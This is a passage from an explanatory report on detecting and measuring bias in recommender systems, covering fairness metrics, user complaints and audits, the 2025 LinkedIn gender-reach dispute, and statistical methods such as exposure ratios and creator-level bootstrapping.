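The engineers got on much better with their legal teams, who were involved from the start and gave a clear yes or no with reasons. Several wanted equally clear fairness guidelines. They may be asking too much, because whether a model may use a person's religion has a definite answer, but it can take weeks to investigate a suspicion that a deep learning model disadvantages some group. Yan and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully resolve this tension.

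### Where home-made metrics go wrong

Engineers who rely on experience look for the kinds of bias they have seen before. If a previous system was unfair to small towns, their next metric will probably compare towns, and a good result will make the whole system seem fair. One participant, who kept correcting the model according to users' new data, conceded that this risked "some confirmatory bias" but said "it works for now". A metric based on a hunch can test that hunch, but it doesn't show whether the system is unfair to groups nobody thought to check.

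Teams can widen their search for bias a little by keeping test accounts for imaginary people. One of Smith's experts belonged to a team that did this for people such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the model recommended to them. The expert knew that this was no substitute for recruiting real nurses in Bangladesh. The method also covers only the kinds of people that someone on the team thinks of.

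A second weakness is that teams forget what their metrics mean. About half of the engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed had trouble reusing their own company's earlier metrics. They could find the code and its comments but not the reasoning behind the code, so they did not know whether the metrics were safe to use. One engineer liked the idea of documentation but was unsure how specific to make it.

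A bias metric's result can depend on details that its name leaves out. Suppose creators from one region upload 20% of all videos. A safety filter removes many of them, leaving the region with 15% of the videos that reach the ranking model, and the region gets 12% of impressions. Its exposure ratio is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 if a team counts all uploads, but 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 if the team counts only videos that passed the filter. If the company requires at least 0.8, the system fails on the first count and passes on the second. An engineer who inherits a script labelled "exposure ratio" can't interpret the result without knowing which count it uses.

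The same example shows how teams' standards can diverge. The safety filter team and the ranking model team might each report an exposure ratio in good faith, and the head of the product would compare two numbers that measure different things. Smith and Beattie warned that this could happen in large companies without shared values and support, and that it could cause harm later. Yan and colleagues add that nobody may have checked whether a new metric measures what its author thinks it does.

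### The case for metrics that fit the product

Standard metrics alone would not solve these problems, because some concerns are specific to one product. Yan and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose platform lowered the ranking of goods with prices kept artificially low by government subsidies designed to win market dominance. A general-purpose fairness metric would probably not cover this. Another engineer said that each module of the system needed a different correction.

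Even with a familiar metric, only the company can set the goal, because measurement can show whether a system balances different people's interests as intended, but not how it should balance them. *Applying algorithmic fairness approaches to production systems*, by a team at Meta, separates these two questions.

Kiva, a website through which people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, shows why the first question is difficult. Smith and colleagues studied interviews with Kiva employees from nine teams. Ranking risky loans higher helps borrowers in unstable markets, but lenders face more defaults, which may leave less money for future loans. Ranking safe loans higher protects lenders but further excludes people in risky places. Kiva can calculate how much exposure risky loans get under either policy, but it can't choose between the policies from that number alone.

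Familiar formulas also have a practical advantage. Several of Smith's experts said that executives more readily support a metric they can understand. One accepted that a simpler metric may give a worse evaluation, but saw it as a starting point that a team can improve.

Teams don't need a new formula for every bias they suspect. In the video service example, the team has to fit three things to its product: the group (creators with older phones), the harm (too few impressions) and the list of videos that the service could have shown. The final division is the same as for any other group. Many problems arise because teams don't write down those three choices, which they can do whether they use their own formula or an existing one.

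### Proposals for better records and earlier involvement

Yan and colleagues recommend that companies document their metrics and past work on fairness, and design new metrics so that other teams can adapt them. They want fairness teams to get involved while engineers are still collecting data, and the two groups to meet more often to agree on terms. They also suggest that companies make reading research an official part of the job and fund work on comparing very large numbers of groups. These proposals respond to what the engineers said, but Yan and colleagues did not test any of them.

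*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) shows that large-scale documentation is at least possible. It studied an audio-streaming platform that introduced central requirements for its algorithmic systems in 2021. Practitioners there completed 107 assessments of systems for personalisation, recommendation and subscriptions. For each assessment, they answered more than two dozen questions, including whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners, what it had found, what it had changed as a result, and whether it had a threshold for correcting a problem. Teams with no measurements had to describe the tests they needed and say when they planned to run them.

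A form like this would help the engineer who didn't know how specific to be, and it would give the next team a record to consult. It would still leave other difficulties that Ashar and colleagues found, including uncertainty about how to evaluate fairness at all, old technical problems, and a lack of people and priority for the work. They studied what practitioners struggle with, so their findings aren't evidence that better records lead a company to find more biases.

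Like interviewees in Yan and colleagues' study, one of Smith's experts favored involving evaluators early, so that they can build stronger tests as they learn where the risks lie instead of running a single check at the end. But another cited a "very big conflict of interest" between the people who want to ship a model and those who check it as a reason to keep them apart. Yan and colleagues suggest adding fairness roles inside engineering teams, which might prevent outdated advice but weaken the evaluators' independence. A company could reduce that risk by having evaluators attend design meetings from the first week but report to a different manager.

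A large company could test fairly cheaply whether any of this works. It starts many projects a year, so it could assign a fairness team early to a random half of them, then compare how many biases were found in each half before launch and how many only afterwards. Both halves would need the same checks. Otherwise, the projects with an early fairness team might look worse simply because someone had searched them harder.

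## Using reports from users

A team can build a metric for a bias only after someone suspects it, and the first hint often comes from outside the company. Reports from users can help a team decide what to investigate. But people who report problems are not a random sample of the people who have them, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is.

### What different kinds of feedback reveal

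Most feedback comes from users' behaviour. The system records clicks, skips and viewing times for every user, including those who would never complain, so a sudden fall in one group's clicks can reveal a problem that nobody has reported. The cause is harder to determine, because people skip videos for different reasons, such as boredom, the wrong language or an interruption.

A report button in the product links a complaint to one item at one moment, so an engineer can look up the request in the logs. However, a menu that offers only "spam", "offensive" and "not interested" has no option for a bias the company didn't foresee. The system also uses some of these reports as data. LinkedIn tells members it may use a "Not interested" click to improve their later recommendations, according to *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, a guide by the marketing vendor RecurPost.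 That may help the member, but it doesn't mean anyone at LinkedIn has read the click as a complaint.

Writing to customer support takes more effort, but it lets users describe a harm in their own words. Because staff answer messages one at a time, they may reply to 30 people with the same problem before anyone connects the complaints. In a public campaign, users connect their complaints themselves by comparing experiences, though the most dramatic stories spread furthest.

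Companies can also invite people to test a system. Twitter did this in 2021 with a "bias bounty", which rewarded people for finding harmful biases in its image-cropping software. Invited testing can include people who would never complain unprompted, but the company decides whom to invite and usually what they test.

Providers and users also differ in what they can notice. A creator knows which videos they uploaded and can usually see how many impressions each one got. Users can complain about bad recommendations, but a job seeker can't report a vacancy the system never showed them unless they learn about it elsewhere. Complaints about exposure therefore come mostly from providers, and a team that relies on complaints will tend to miss harm to users.

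Even providers notice changes more easily than constant disadvantages. A creator whose impressions halve in a week can see the drop by comparing with earlier figures. But if the system has ranked a creator's videos too low from the first day, the creator may conclude that viewers don't like the videos.

### Everyday auditing

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the title phrase to describe how ordinary users investigate an algorithm while using it. They collected 15 cases from services including search engines, translation tools and credit cards, and studied four in depth. Typically, a user happens to notice a problem and tells others, who propose and test explanations. The company sometimes makes changes in response, but many audits end before that stage.

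Two of the four cases concerned ratings and reviews. From about 2011, owners of small businesses suspected that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forum. Some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether the reviews would stay visible. Others suggested that Yelp's filter was instead removing reviews from accounts that looked fake because they had no picture and few friends. Shen and colleagues count almost 700 lawsuits, none successful, and the audit never established that the bias existed.

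In the other case, hotel guests on Booking.com gave a stay the lowest mark on every question and expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Guests could not easily talk to each other on the site, so they described the problem in their reviews and tried different combinations of marks on their own. The press took little notice, but the guests were right, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

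The amount of publicity therefore did not show how strong the evidence was. The Booking.com guests' claim was easier to test because they chose all the ratings themselves and could see the resulting score. A business owner on Yelp could not see what information the filter had used, and creators who wonder why a feed shows their videos less often have the same problem.

Shen and colleagues also separate problems that a single example can prove from those that require a comparison. If a photo app labels a picture of Black people "gorillas", that picture is enough to justify a fix. Most complaints about exposure require a comparison. To show that a feed gives one group less exposure, someone has to compare many items from several groups. Users can report this suspicion but rarely have the data to test it.

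Users who suspect bias may also change the data. When TikTok users concluded that its For You page was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, some deliberately engaged with those videos and commented on them to raise their reach. This may have helped the creators, but TikTok's logs from that period would show unusually high engagement with the videos. A team measuring at that time could therefore underestimate any gap in reach between these creators and others.

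The 15 cases over-represent everyday audits that attracted attention, because Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases and looked for more in the news and on social media. The cases therefore can't show how often users' suspicions turn out to be correct.

### Why companies involve users

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All 12 had tried to involve users in testing AI products for harmful behaviour, and two worked on recommender systems. Nine had run studies with individual users, eight had held focus groups, and four had added ways for users to report problems from within the product.

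They gave three main reasons. One was that standard fairness metrics could not show how a harm felt or why people objected to it. A researcher who worked on recommendations said it was not enough for users to flag a recommendation as stereotypical, because the team needed to know why they thought so before it could design a fix. Another reason was the team's own blind spots. The same researcher's team had first written cards describing invented personas to imagine how different people would see its recommendations, but found that a group of white people could not learn what Black artists thought this way.

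Five practitioners collected users' words for a third reason, to persuade colleagues to fix a problem. One said that users' descriptions of bad experiences moved business owners more than numbers did. Yet all 12 said they needed clear figures to convince managers and other teams, so a good report apparently needs both figures and users' accounts.

A team can miss a problem if it combines reports carelessly. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company pays many people to label data and may discard the answers of someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else. One practitioner pointed out that in a search for bias, this person may have noticed a real problem. Suppose that 50 people test a job recommender, and four of them use wheelchairs. All four say that it keeps recommending work on building sites, while the other 46 report no problem. By majority vote, the system passes 46 to 4. When the team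 separates the answers by group, it finds that every wheelchair user had the problem. Four people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but their reports are a good reason to recruit more wheelchair users.

Everyone in the study had trouble finding the right people. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts or earlier users, so they struggled to reach communities that their colleagues didn't already know. Deciding how much guidance to give was also difficult. Testers without instructions misunderstood the task or left out details the team needed, but too many instructions might lead them to look only for biases the team had already thought of.

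Eight of the 12 also said that companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One practitioner, whose company makes a search tool for academic papers, said that a complaint from researchers at a major institute would come before one from a single user at a community college, and that it was all about "yelling power". Another described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve research with a new community, but no such evidence existed because the company had never counted those people as users.

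All the participants worked in the United States, most of them at large companies, and all cared about the subject. Other companies probably do less to involve users. The study explains why teams involve users, but it doesn't show how well this works because Deng and colleagues didn't measure how many biases these methods found.

### When complaint counts mislead

The number of complaints from a group depends on three things:

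complaints = users × share affected × share of affected users who complain

Only the middle term measures how common the problem is. Suppose that a recommender system harms people in two groups, and each person who complains does so once:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share affected | 10% | 2% |
| Users affected | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Affected users who complain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
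| Complaints | 10 | 200 |
| Complaints per 10,000 users | 1 | 2 |

The problem is five times as common in group A, but group B sends 20 times as many complaints. B has ten times as many users, and they are ten times as likely to complain when something goes wrong. A team that ranks problems by complaints will therefore start with B. Dividing by the number of users corrects only for the difference in group size, so B still looks twice as bad.

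The team might still decide to help B first, since B has twice as many affected people. But the team can't make that decision sensibly from the complaints, which suggest that B's problem is both larger and more common.

Many things affect how likely a group is to report a problem. People may not speak the language of the report form, or may expect no answer. Business owners on Yelp had their livelihoods at stake and a forum where they could organise, while Booking.com's guests had neither. Reporting rates can also change over time, so complaints may jump only because a newspaper ran a story or the company moved the report button.

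A random check avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how many affected people complain. If the team picks 500 users at random from each group and examines what the system did for them, it should find about 50 affected people in A and about 10 in B.

### The LinkedIn dispute

In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn reported that their posts reached more people after they changed their listed gender to male. Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* traces the dispute to a test by the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to publish the same post as they did at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts reached more people. Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* dates the test to summer 2025 and reports that Gallop's post reached about 800 people,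 while each man got several thousand impressions. Gallop took the results to LinkedIn, whose investigation "came to nothing", according to TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

Four accounts can't separate the effect of gender from everything else that differs between their owners. The women who followed had a simpler idea, which was to change their own profiles and see what happened. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, collected some of the early results. These are the best-documented tests:

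| Person | What they changed | What they reported | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and wording of posts, for a week | Post views up 399% | Rosseinsky |
| Felice Ayling | Gender | Impressions more than doubled over about three months | Rosseinsky |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender, name and photo, for 48 hours | Reach rose | Rosseinsky |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
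| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns one week, gender the next | Reposted content rose from under 150 impressions to 30,717 | Telford |
| Cass Cooper | Profile of a white man, then of a Black man | Reach fell, and fell furthest as a Black man | Telford |

Even the best-known figure is uncertain. A 399% rise would mean that Cornish's views were about five times as high as before, but Telford says they quadrupled.

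Cooper, who is Black and whose reach didn't rise, had objected that white women were treating their results as universal. Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found that some of the other women and men who tried the experiment saw no meaningful change.

Users rarely notice what a feed has left out, but in Ratcliffe's test one follower did. The follower had asked months earlier for notifications of Ratcliffe's posts, and said that they began to appear only once Ratcliffe presented as a man. Without that request, the follower could not have known that posts had been missing.

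#### What else could explain the jumps

Cornish changed the gender setting but also had ChatGPT rewrite the profile and some old posts that had done badly, replacing words such as "communicator" with phrases about driving growth. The rise in views may have come entirely from the new wording. Changing a name or photo creates a different problem, because readers see the change and may respond better to a man. Ayling and Taylor avoided these problems by changing only their gender setting, so theirs are the most informative of the positive results.

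Timing could still explain those two. LinkedIn was changing its feed throughout the period. In July 2025, *LinkedIn rolling back algorithm change* (Keys, 2025) reported that the company was withdrawing an experiment that had filled feeds with posts up to three weeks old. In August, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering wrote that the company had recently added large language models to the systems that classify and distribute posts. Ayling's reach grew over the following months, but it might have risen anyway. Members were also posting 15% more than a year earlier, which changed the competition between posts. Ferguson's test also compares just one day with the seven before it, so an unusually good day can produce a large percentage increase.

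Chance can produce big jumps as well. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* reports that two consecutive posts from one account got 28,873 and 181,026 impressions. The second got more than six times as many, although fewer people reacted to it. This jump is bigger than Cornish's, and Carta mentions no change of gender. A week's total should vary less than a single post's, but these figures show that a fivefold rise on one account is weak evidence of bias.

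Several of the women also began their tests because their reach had been low. If the drop was partly bad luck, their reach would tend to recover whatever they changed. The same applies to reposting content that did badly the first time, as Cornish and Maron both did.

Selective reporting makes all of this worse. Suppose 1,000 women change their gender setting and this has no effect on their reach, but reach happens to double that week for 100 of them. If half of those 100 post about their results, but only 5% of the other 900 do, readers will see 50 posts about a doubling and 45 about other results. Most of the posts would then seem to support an effect that doesn't exist.

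None of this shows that the women were wrong. Ayling called the test "in no way scientific" but thought the pattern deserved investigation, which is a fair assessment of the evidence.

#### What LinkedIn's reply covers

LinkedIn answered on November 20, 2025, in "Putting members first," an engineering blog post by Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI and AI governance. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes the post at length.

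Jain wrote that LinkedIn's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. LinkedIn can check this in its own code, and a false claim this specific would embarrass the company. If the claim is true, changing the gender setting alone can't have caused the jumps that Ayling and Taylor reported. Jain added that LinkedIn's teams had tested some of the members' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns did not influence distribution. But the passages quoted from the post don't include the number of comparisons tested or the method, so nobody outside LinkedIn can judge that work.

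According to the reply, LinkedIn also tests whether its systems rank one group systematically lower than another, and whether one group gets a worse feed, for example if women see more irrelevant posts than men. A spokesperson told Rosseinsky that the company checks for gender-related disparities across millions of posts. These are the right checks, but neither statement includes their results. Measuring these differences requires data on gender. Social Media Today suggests that LinkedIn must therefore be able to adjust reach by gender, but a company can keep such data for its auditors and withhold it from the ranking model.

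The reply leaves open whether women's posts get less exposure for indirect reasons. Jain wrote that the feed uses a member's position, industry, network and activity, and Hinchliffe points out that men's advantages at work could carry over into the feed through position and network. The wording of posts could also matter. Carol Kulik, a professor at the University of South Australia who studies workplaces, told Telford that business language is very male and that the algorithm would of course be sensitive to gendered language. Her suggestion is plausible because Pagan and colleagues found that language models can favour some groups based on the text of posts alone, though their experiment used posts from X.

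Most of Jain's reply is about treatment, while many of the women were asking about results. LinkedIn's researchers have long distinguished equal treatment from equal results. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) says in its abstract that the company's fairness framework separates the two. LinkedIn's Saint-Jacques had earlier told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way may not make their outcomes equal. At the time, LinkedIn was checking even changes that seemed neutral, such as whether people reset a password by text message or email, and found that some affected certain groups more than others.

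#### What would settle it

LinkedIn could test whether the gender setting affects a post's reach by rerunning stored requests with only that setting changed and checking whether any post's score moves. Outsiders could recruit several hundred volunteers, switch the setting for a random half, keep names, photos and writing style the same, and publish every result. Enterprise Nation's *Is LinkedIn's algorithm rewarding "male-coded" content?* (2025) reports that some men switched their setting to female. If being listed as male increases reach, theirs should have fallen, but a few volunteers who choose which results to publish can't settle the question either.

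To answer the broader question of whether women's posts get less exposure than men's, LinkedIn would have to publish the number of eligible posts and impressions for each gender, before and after it introduced large language models. It could then report how much of any gap remains when comparing posts with similar topics, wording and audiences. If the gap disappears among posts with similar wording, it probably arises through wording, but women still have less reach overall.

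The 2026 follow-ups don't settle either question. *Manning up on LinkedIn* (Hite, 2026), written for estate agents in March, describes changing a personal profile, which is one more test on one account. That month LinkedIn also described a rebuilt feed, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026), so the 2025 tests may concern parts of the system that no longer exist. RecurPost quotes LinkedIn as saying that the new ranking model never relies on demographic attributes. But ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Feed Uses LLMs to Serve 1.3 Billion Users* explains that the new feed gives a language model text containing each post's wording and information about its author, so the question about wording is at least as relevant as before. LinkedIn changed the feed again in November. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*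 (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a model that picks posts from people a member doesn't follow.

Outsiders can collect evidence systematically, though this is difficult. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) describes an independent audit of the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. The auditors had no internal access and had to infer candidates' demographic traits. The audit covered a different product, so it can't resolve the dispute about the feed, but that dispute lacked this sort of organised data collection.

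### How to handle a report

The team should first record the context, before the logs expire. For the creators with older phones, that means which videos they are complaining about, when they uploaded them, how many impressions they got before and after the change, which version of the app they used, and whether they were in an A/B test. The team should also ask what else changed, since a creator who bought a new microphone in the same week has a confounded test, as Cornish did. It helps to keep what people observed separate from their explanation. The team can check "My impressions fell by half in May", which may be true even if "you are punishing me for not buying adverts" is wrong.

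All 12 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study had trouble obtaining demographic data because of privacy and legal concerns. The form for reporting bias should therefore make questions about personal traits optional and explain why the company is asking them.

Next, somebody has to group similar reports. Shen and colleagues suggest that users could divide this work, with some looking for a pattern behind individual examples and others summarising what the group has learned. A company's staff can do the same jobs. Staff should group reports by symptom and by the part of the product involved, because people with the same problem often explain it differently. Among creators with old phones, one may blame the region filter, another may blame the competition, and a third may think their videos have become boring. A report that fits no group should stay on the list, since it may be the first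 sign of a problem in a small community. If one example, such as a racist label, is enough to show that something is wrong, the team can fix it without waiting for a pattern.

The team then looks for affected people who did not complain. It can compare how the system treated videos from a random sample of creators with older phones and a random sample of creators with newer ones. It should also talk to some of these creators, including those whose language the support team doesn't speak. If only the complainers have lost reach, the phone is probably not the cause. If creators who did not complain have lost reach too, the problem is larger than the complaints suggested.

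The team should write down a claim that could turn out to be false before it analyses the full data. For example, it could write "Over the next four weeks, eligible videos from older phones will get fewer impressions each than other videos uploaded in the same countries." "The system is unfair to people with old phones" is too vague to test. The team should also write down how small a difference it would ignore. The test should use data from after the complaints, because they came from people whose videos had just done badly, and some of those people would recover anyway.

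Finally, the team tells the people who complained what it checked, what it found and what it will change. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it if the company doesn't fix it by an agreed date. This gives the company time to act and gives the user some assurance that it will. If the team finds no difference, it should include the figures in its reply, because people who have seen their reach fall sharply have little reason to accept a denial without evidence.

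## Turning a suspicion into a metric

Once the video service's team has written down the complaint about older phones, it has to turn the complaint into a number that somebody else could check. This takes several choices, each of which can change the result. The team should make them before it looks at the data, because otherwise it can usually find a denominator that gives a reassuring answer.

### Who loses what

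The team's written claim should name the group, the loss and the comparison. The team also needs a rule for who belongs to the group. If the group is creators with older phones, an older phone could be any model released more than four years ago. A creator who uses two phones could count if more than half of their uploads in the past 90 days came from the older one. Other rules would be just as reasonable, but these are specific enough for a colleague to produce the same list of creators. If nobody can name a group yet, the team needs a different tool, such as an inequality index.

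Smith and Beattie warn that it is hard to turn a harm described in words into a number that represents it. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what its users think it captures. If the creators' real concern is their income, a count of impressions is only a proxy for it.

### Which outcome to measure

| Outcome | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
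| Exposure | What the system gave each group | Ignores what viewers did next |
| Clicks | What viewers did with the items they saw | Mixes the system's choices with viewers' tastes |
| Quality of recommendations | How well users' lists suit them | Usually treats a click or a long view as proof of satisfaction |
| Income | What providers earn in the end | Changes slowly and depends on much else |

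The creators complain that the service rarely shows their videos, so exposure is the natural metric. Clicks would be harder to interpret. If the group had 12% of impressions but only 9% of clicks, viewers may have liked the videos less, or the system may have shown them to the wrong viewers.

Many creators care more about income than exposure, but exposure usually changes first. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) note that professional creators' income depends largely on their views and followers, which depend on the recommender system. A team can therefore measure exposure now and check income some months later.

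### The exposure ratio and its denominator

The 2,000 creators with older phones are 20% of the service's creators, upload 15% of the eligible videos and get 12% of the million daily impressions. The exposure ratio divides that last share by the group's share of what could have been shown, which the team can count in creators or in videos:

| Denominator | Exposure ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
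| Creators | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | A creator in the group gets 60 impressions a day, while the average creator gets 100 |
| Eligible videos | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80 | A video from the group gets 80 impressions for every 100 that the average eligible video gets |

The first ratio measures how much exposure these creators get, while the second measures how the system treats their videos once they are eligible to be shown. The ratios differ because the group has only three quarters as many eligible videos per creator as the average (15 ÷ 20 = 0.75), and 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

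Neither ratio alone proves unfairness. The 0.60 may partly reflect a choice, if creators with older phones upload less often. Dividing by eligible videos removes that explanation but can hide a harm, for example if a filter rejects blurry videos and older phones record more of them. The 0.80 might also have an innocent cause, such as viewers preferring sharper pictures. Even a ratio of 1 would not prove the system fair, because the group's videos might be better than average and deserve more exposure. The team should report both ratios and then find where the gap arises.

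#### Compared with whom?

Both ratios compare the group with the average for everyone, including the group itself. The team could instead compare it with everyone else. The other creators have 85% of the eligible videos and 88% of the impressions, so their ratio is 88 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.04. Dividing the group's ratio of 0.80 by 1.04 gives about 0.77. If the company requires at least 0.8, the service passes on the first comparison but fails on the second.

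*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) calls this second kind of comparison, between two groups, the "exposure ratio". *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) explains that other metrics compare exposure with a target that somebody has to choose. For example, a company might decide that a group with 20% of the creators should get 20% of the exposure.

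#### Adjusting for relevance

*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) describes some metrics that leave out item relevance and others that divide exposure by it. Suppose viewers watch 36% of the group's videos to the end, compared with 40% of other videos. The group's relevance is then 0.9 times that of the others, and the adjusted exposure ratio is 0.77 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.86. By this measure, viewers' reactions account for part of the gap.

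The adjustment depends on accurate relevance data. These completion rates come from viewers the system selected, and those viewers may have been a poor match for the videos. Teams sometimes use relevance scores from the ranking model itself, which are even less reliable for this purpose. If the model underrates the group's videos, dividing by its scores makes their low exposure look justified. The adjusted ratio is therefore useful alongside the unadjusted one but is a poor replacement for it.

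### Weighting by position

To allow for the extra attention that the top of a list gets, teams usually give each impression a weight of

weight = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

The weight is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.33 at rank 7. Suppose two videos get three impressions each. One appears at ranks 1, 3 and 7, for a total weight of 1.83, while the other appears at rank 7 every time, for a total of 1. Their impression counts are equal, but the second video has 55% of the first one's weighted exposure.

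Weighting also shows how much a slight disadvantage in scores can reduce a group's exposure. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) warns that minimal differences in relevance scores can become large differences in visibility. If six videos have almost identical scores but one group's three score just below the other group's three, the lower-scoring group takes ranks 4 to 6 and gets 45% less weighted exposure.

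The logarithm is a convention, and other curves give different answers. One alternative assumes that a user who has looked at one item goes on to the next with a fixed probability. Rampisela cites work that set this probability at 0.8 and at 0.5:

| Rule | Rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 80% go on to the next item | 1 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 50% go on to the next item | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

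The choice of rule matters a great deal for a group that appears mostly at rank 7. Layout matters too, because people browse a grid differently from a list. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) stresses that a metric needs a model of how people browse. A company can improve on any of these rules by using its own data to estimate how often users look at each position.

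If the logs record whether a video appeared on the user's screen, as Kuaishou's do, the team can count the videos that appeared without weighting them by rank. Adding rank weights would largely correct twice for users being less likely to see lower-ranked videos.

### How certain is the ratio?

When the system promotes a video, thousands of impressions may follow, all for the same creator, so impressions are not independent. If we treated a million impressions a day as independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.796 to 0.804, which would make 0.80 look more precise than it is. (A method for calculating such intervals should capture the true value about 95 times in 100.)

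Suppose one popular creator with an older phone gets 30,000 of the group's 120,000 impressions. Without that creator, the group's ratio would be about 0.62.

The team can get a valid interval by resampling whole creators, a form of bootstrapping. It draws 10,000 names at random from the list of 10,000 creators, putting each name back before the next draw, so some creators come up several times and others not at all. Each time a creator comes up, the team includes all of that creator's videos and impressions. It then calculates the ratio. After doing all this 1,000 times, the team discards the 25 lowest and 25 highest ratios, and the range of those left is the 95% interval.

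The popular creator alone makes this interval wide, even if every other creator's figures are perfectly steady:

| Times the popular creator comes up | Chance | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.13 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 1.28 or more |

The interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.13. It includes 1, so one day's data can't establish that the group gets less exposure than its share of videos. More days would help, provided that different creators do well on different days.

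In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) repeatedly compared random groups of users whom Facebook had treated identically, so any significant difference was a false alarm. A sound method would raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons. With two weeks of search data, the simpler method of resampling single impressions did so in nearly 50%, while resampling whole users kept the rate close to 5%.

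They resampled users because their experiments assigned users to groups. In the video example, the trait belongs to creators, so the team should resample creators. If the complaint is that one group of users gets worse recommendations, the team should resample users.

Viewers also appear many times in the data, and a few heavy viewers can affect the ratio. Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes how to resample a recommender system's users and items separately. In the Facebook tests, a version of this method tended to give intervals that were slightly too wide. Such intervals are usually better than ones that are far too narrow, but they make a real bias in a small group harder to confirm.

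### Testing the metric on known cases

Before using the metric on the real question, the team should test it on data where the answer is known. One test is to shuffle the "older phone" label among creators at random. Over many shuffles, the ratio should centre on about 1, and about 95% of the intervals should include 1. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow.

The team should also plant a bias and check whether the metric detects it. On a simulated day, the group might have 15% of the eligible videos and 150,000 of the 1,000,000 impressions. If the team deletes a fifth of the group's impressions, the comparison with everyone else gives exactly 0.80. The comparison with the overall average gives 0.82 because the deletion also reduces the total, and an analyst who doesn't expect this might mistake it for a bug.

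Averaging exposure ratios across lists is a common mistake that can make a fair ranking look biased. Suppose a list has two equally good videos, one from each group, and a coin toss decides which comes first. With logarithmic weights, the first group's exposure divided by the second's is 1.58 half the time and 0.63 the other half. The average is 1.11, as if the coin favoured the first group. Schumacher and colleagues point out this defect. The team can avoid it by adding up each group's exposure over all lists, then dividing once.

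They also checked 11 published metrics against 13 desirable properties, and most had only a few. Several metrics gave different extreme scores for lists of different lengths, even when the groups' proportions were the same. If a team lengthens its feed from 10 items to 20, its fairness score may therefore change for that reason alone.

Other published measures can fail more completely. Rampisela analyses FSat, the fraction of items that get at least an equal share of the available places, with that share rounded down to a whole number. Suppose a service has 50,000 videos and shows 10 to each of 1,000 users. An equal share of the 10,000 places is 0.2 per video, which rounds down to zero. Every video meets that threshold, so FSat gives a perfect score of 1 even if all 1,000 users see the same ten videos.

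Rampisela corrects several other measures by rescaling them but finds no similar fix for this defect, which arises whenever there are fewer recommendation slots than items. A team could discover it in minutes by running the measure on the most unequal recommendations they can think of, so even a metric from a respected journal is worth testing this way.

### When personal data are missing

The video service knows which phone each creator uses. Most companies do not know their users' race, religion or disability, and each way of filling the gap brings its own errors:

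| Method | Main error |
|---|---|
| Ask people | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Estimate each person's group from a proxy | Wrong or vague estimates distort the gap, often making it look smaller |
| Compare areas | A pattern among areas may not hold for the people in them |
| Add privacy protection | Deliberate random changes blur the data, and mistakes are harder to spot |

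Asking people about their race and ethnicity respects their own view of who they are. But *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by LinkedIn's own researchers, reports that only about 6% of the company's US members have answered its voluntary survey on the subject. The researchers tried to correct statistically for who had answered. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately. A company needs the size to decide how large a fix to make, so the researchers looked for another method.

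#### Twitter's comparison of counties

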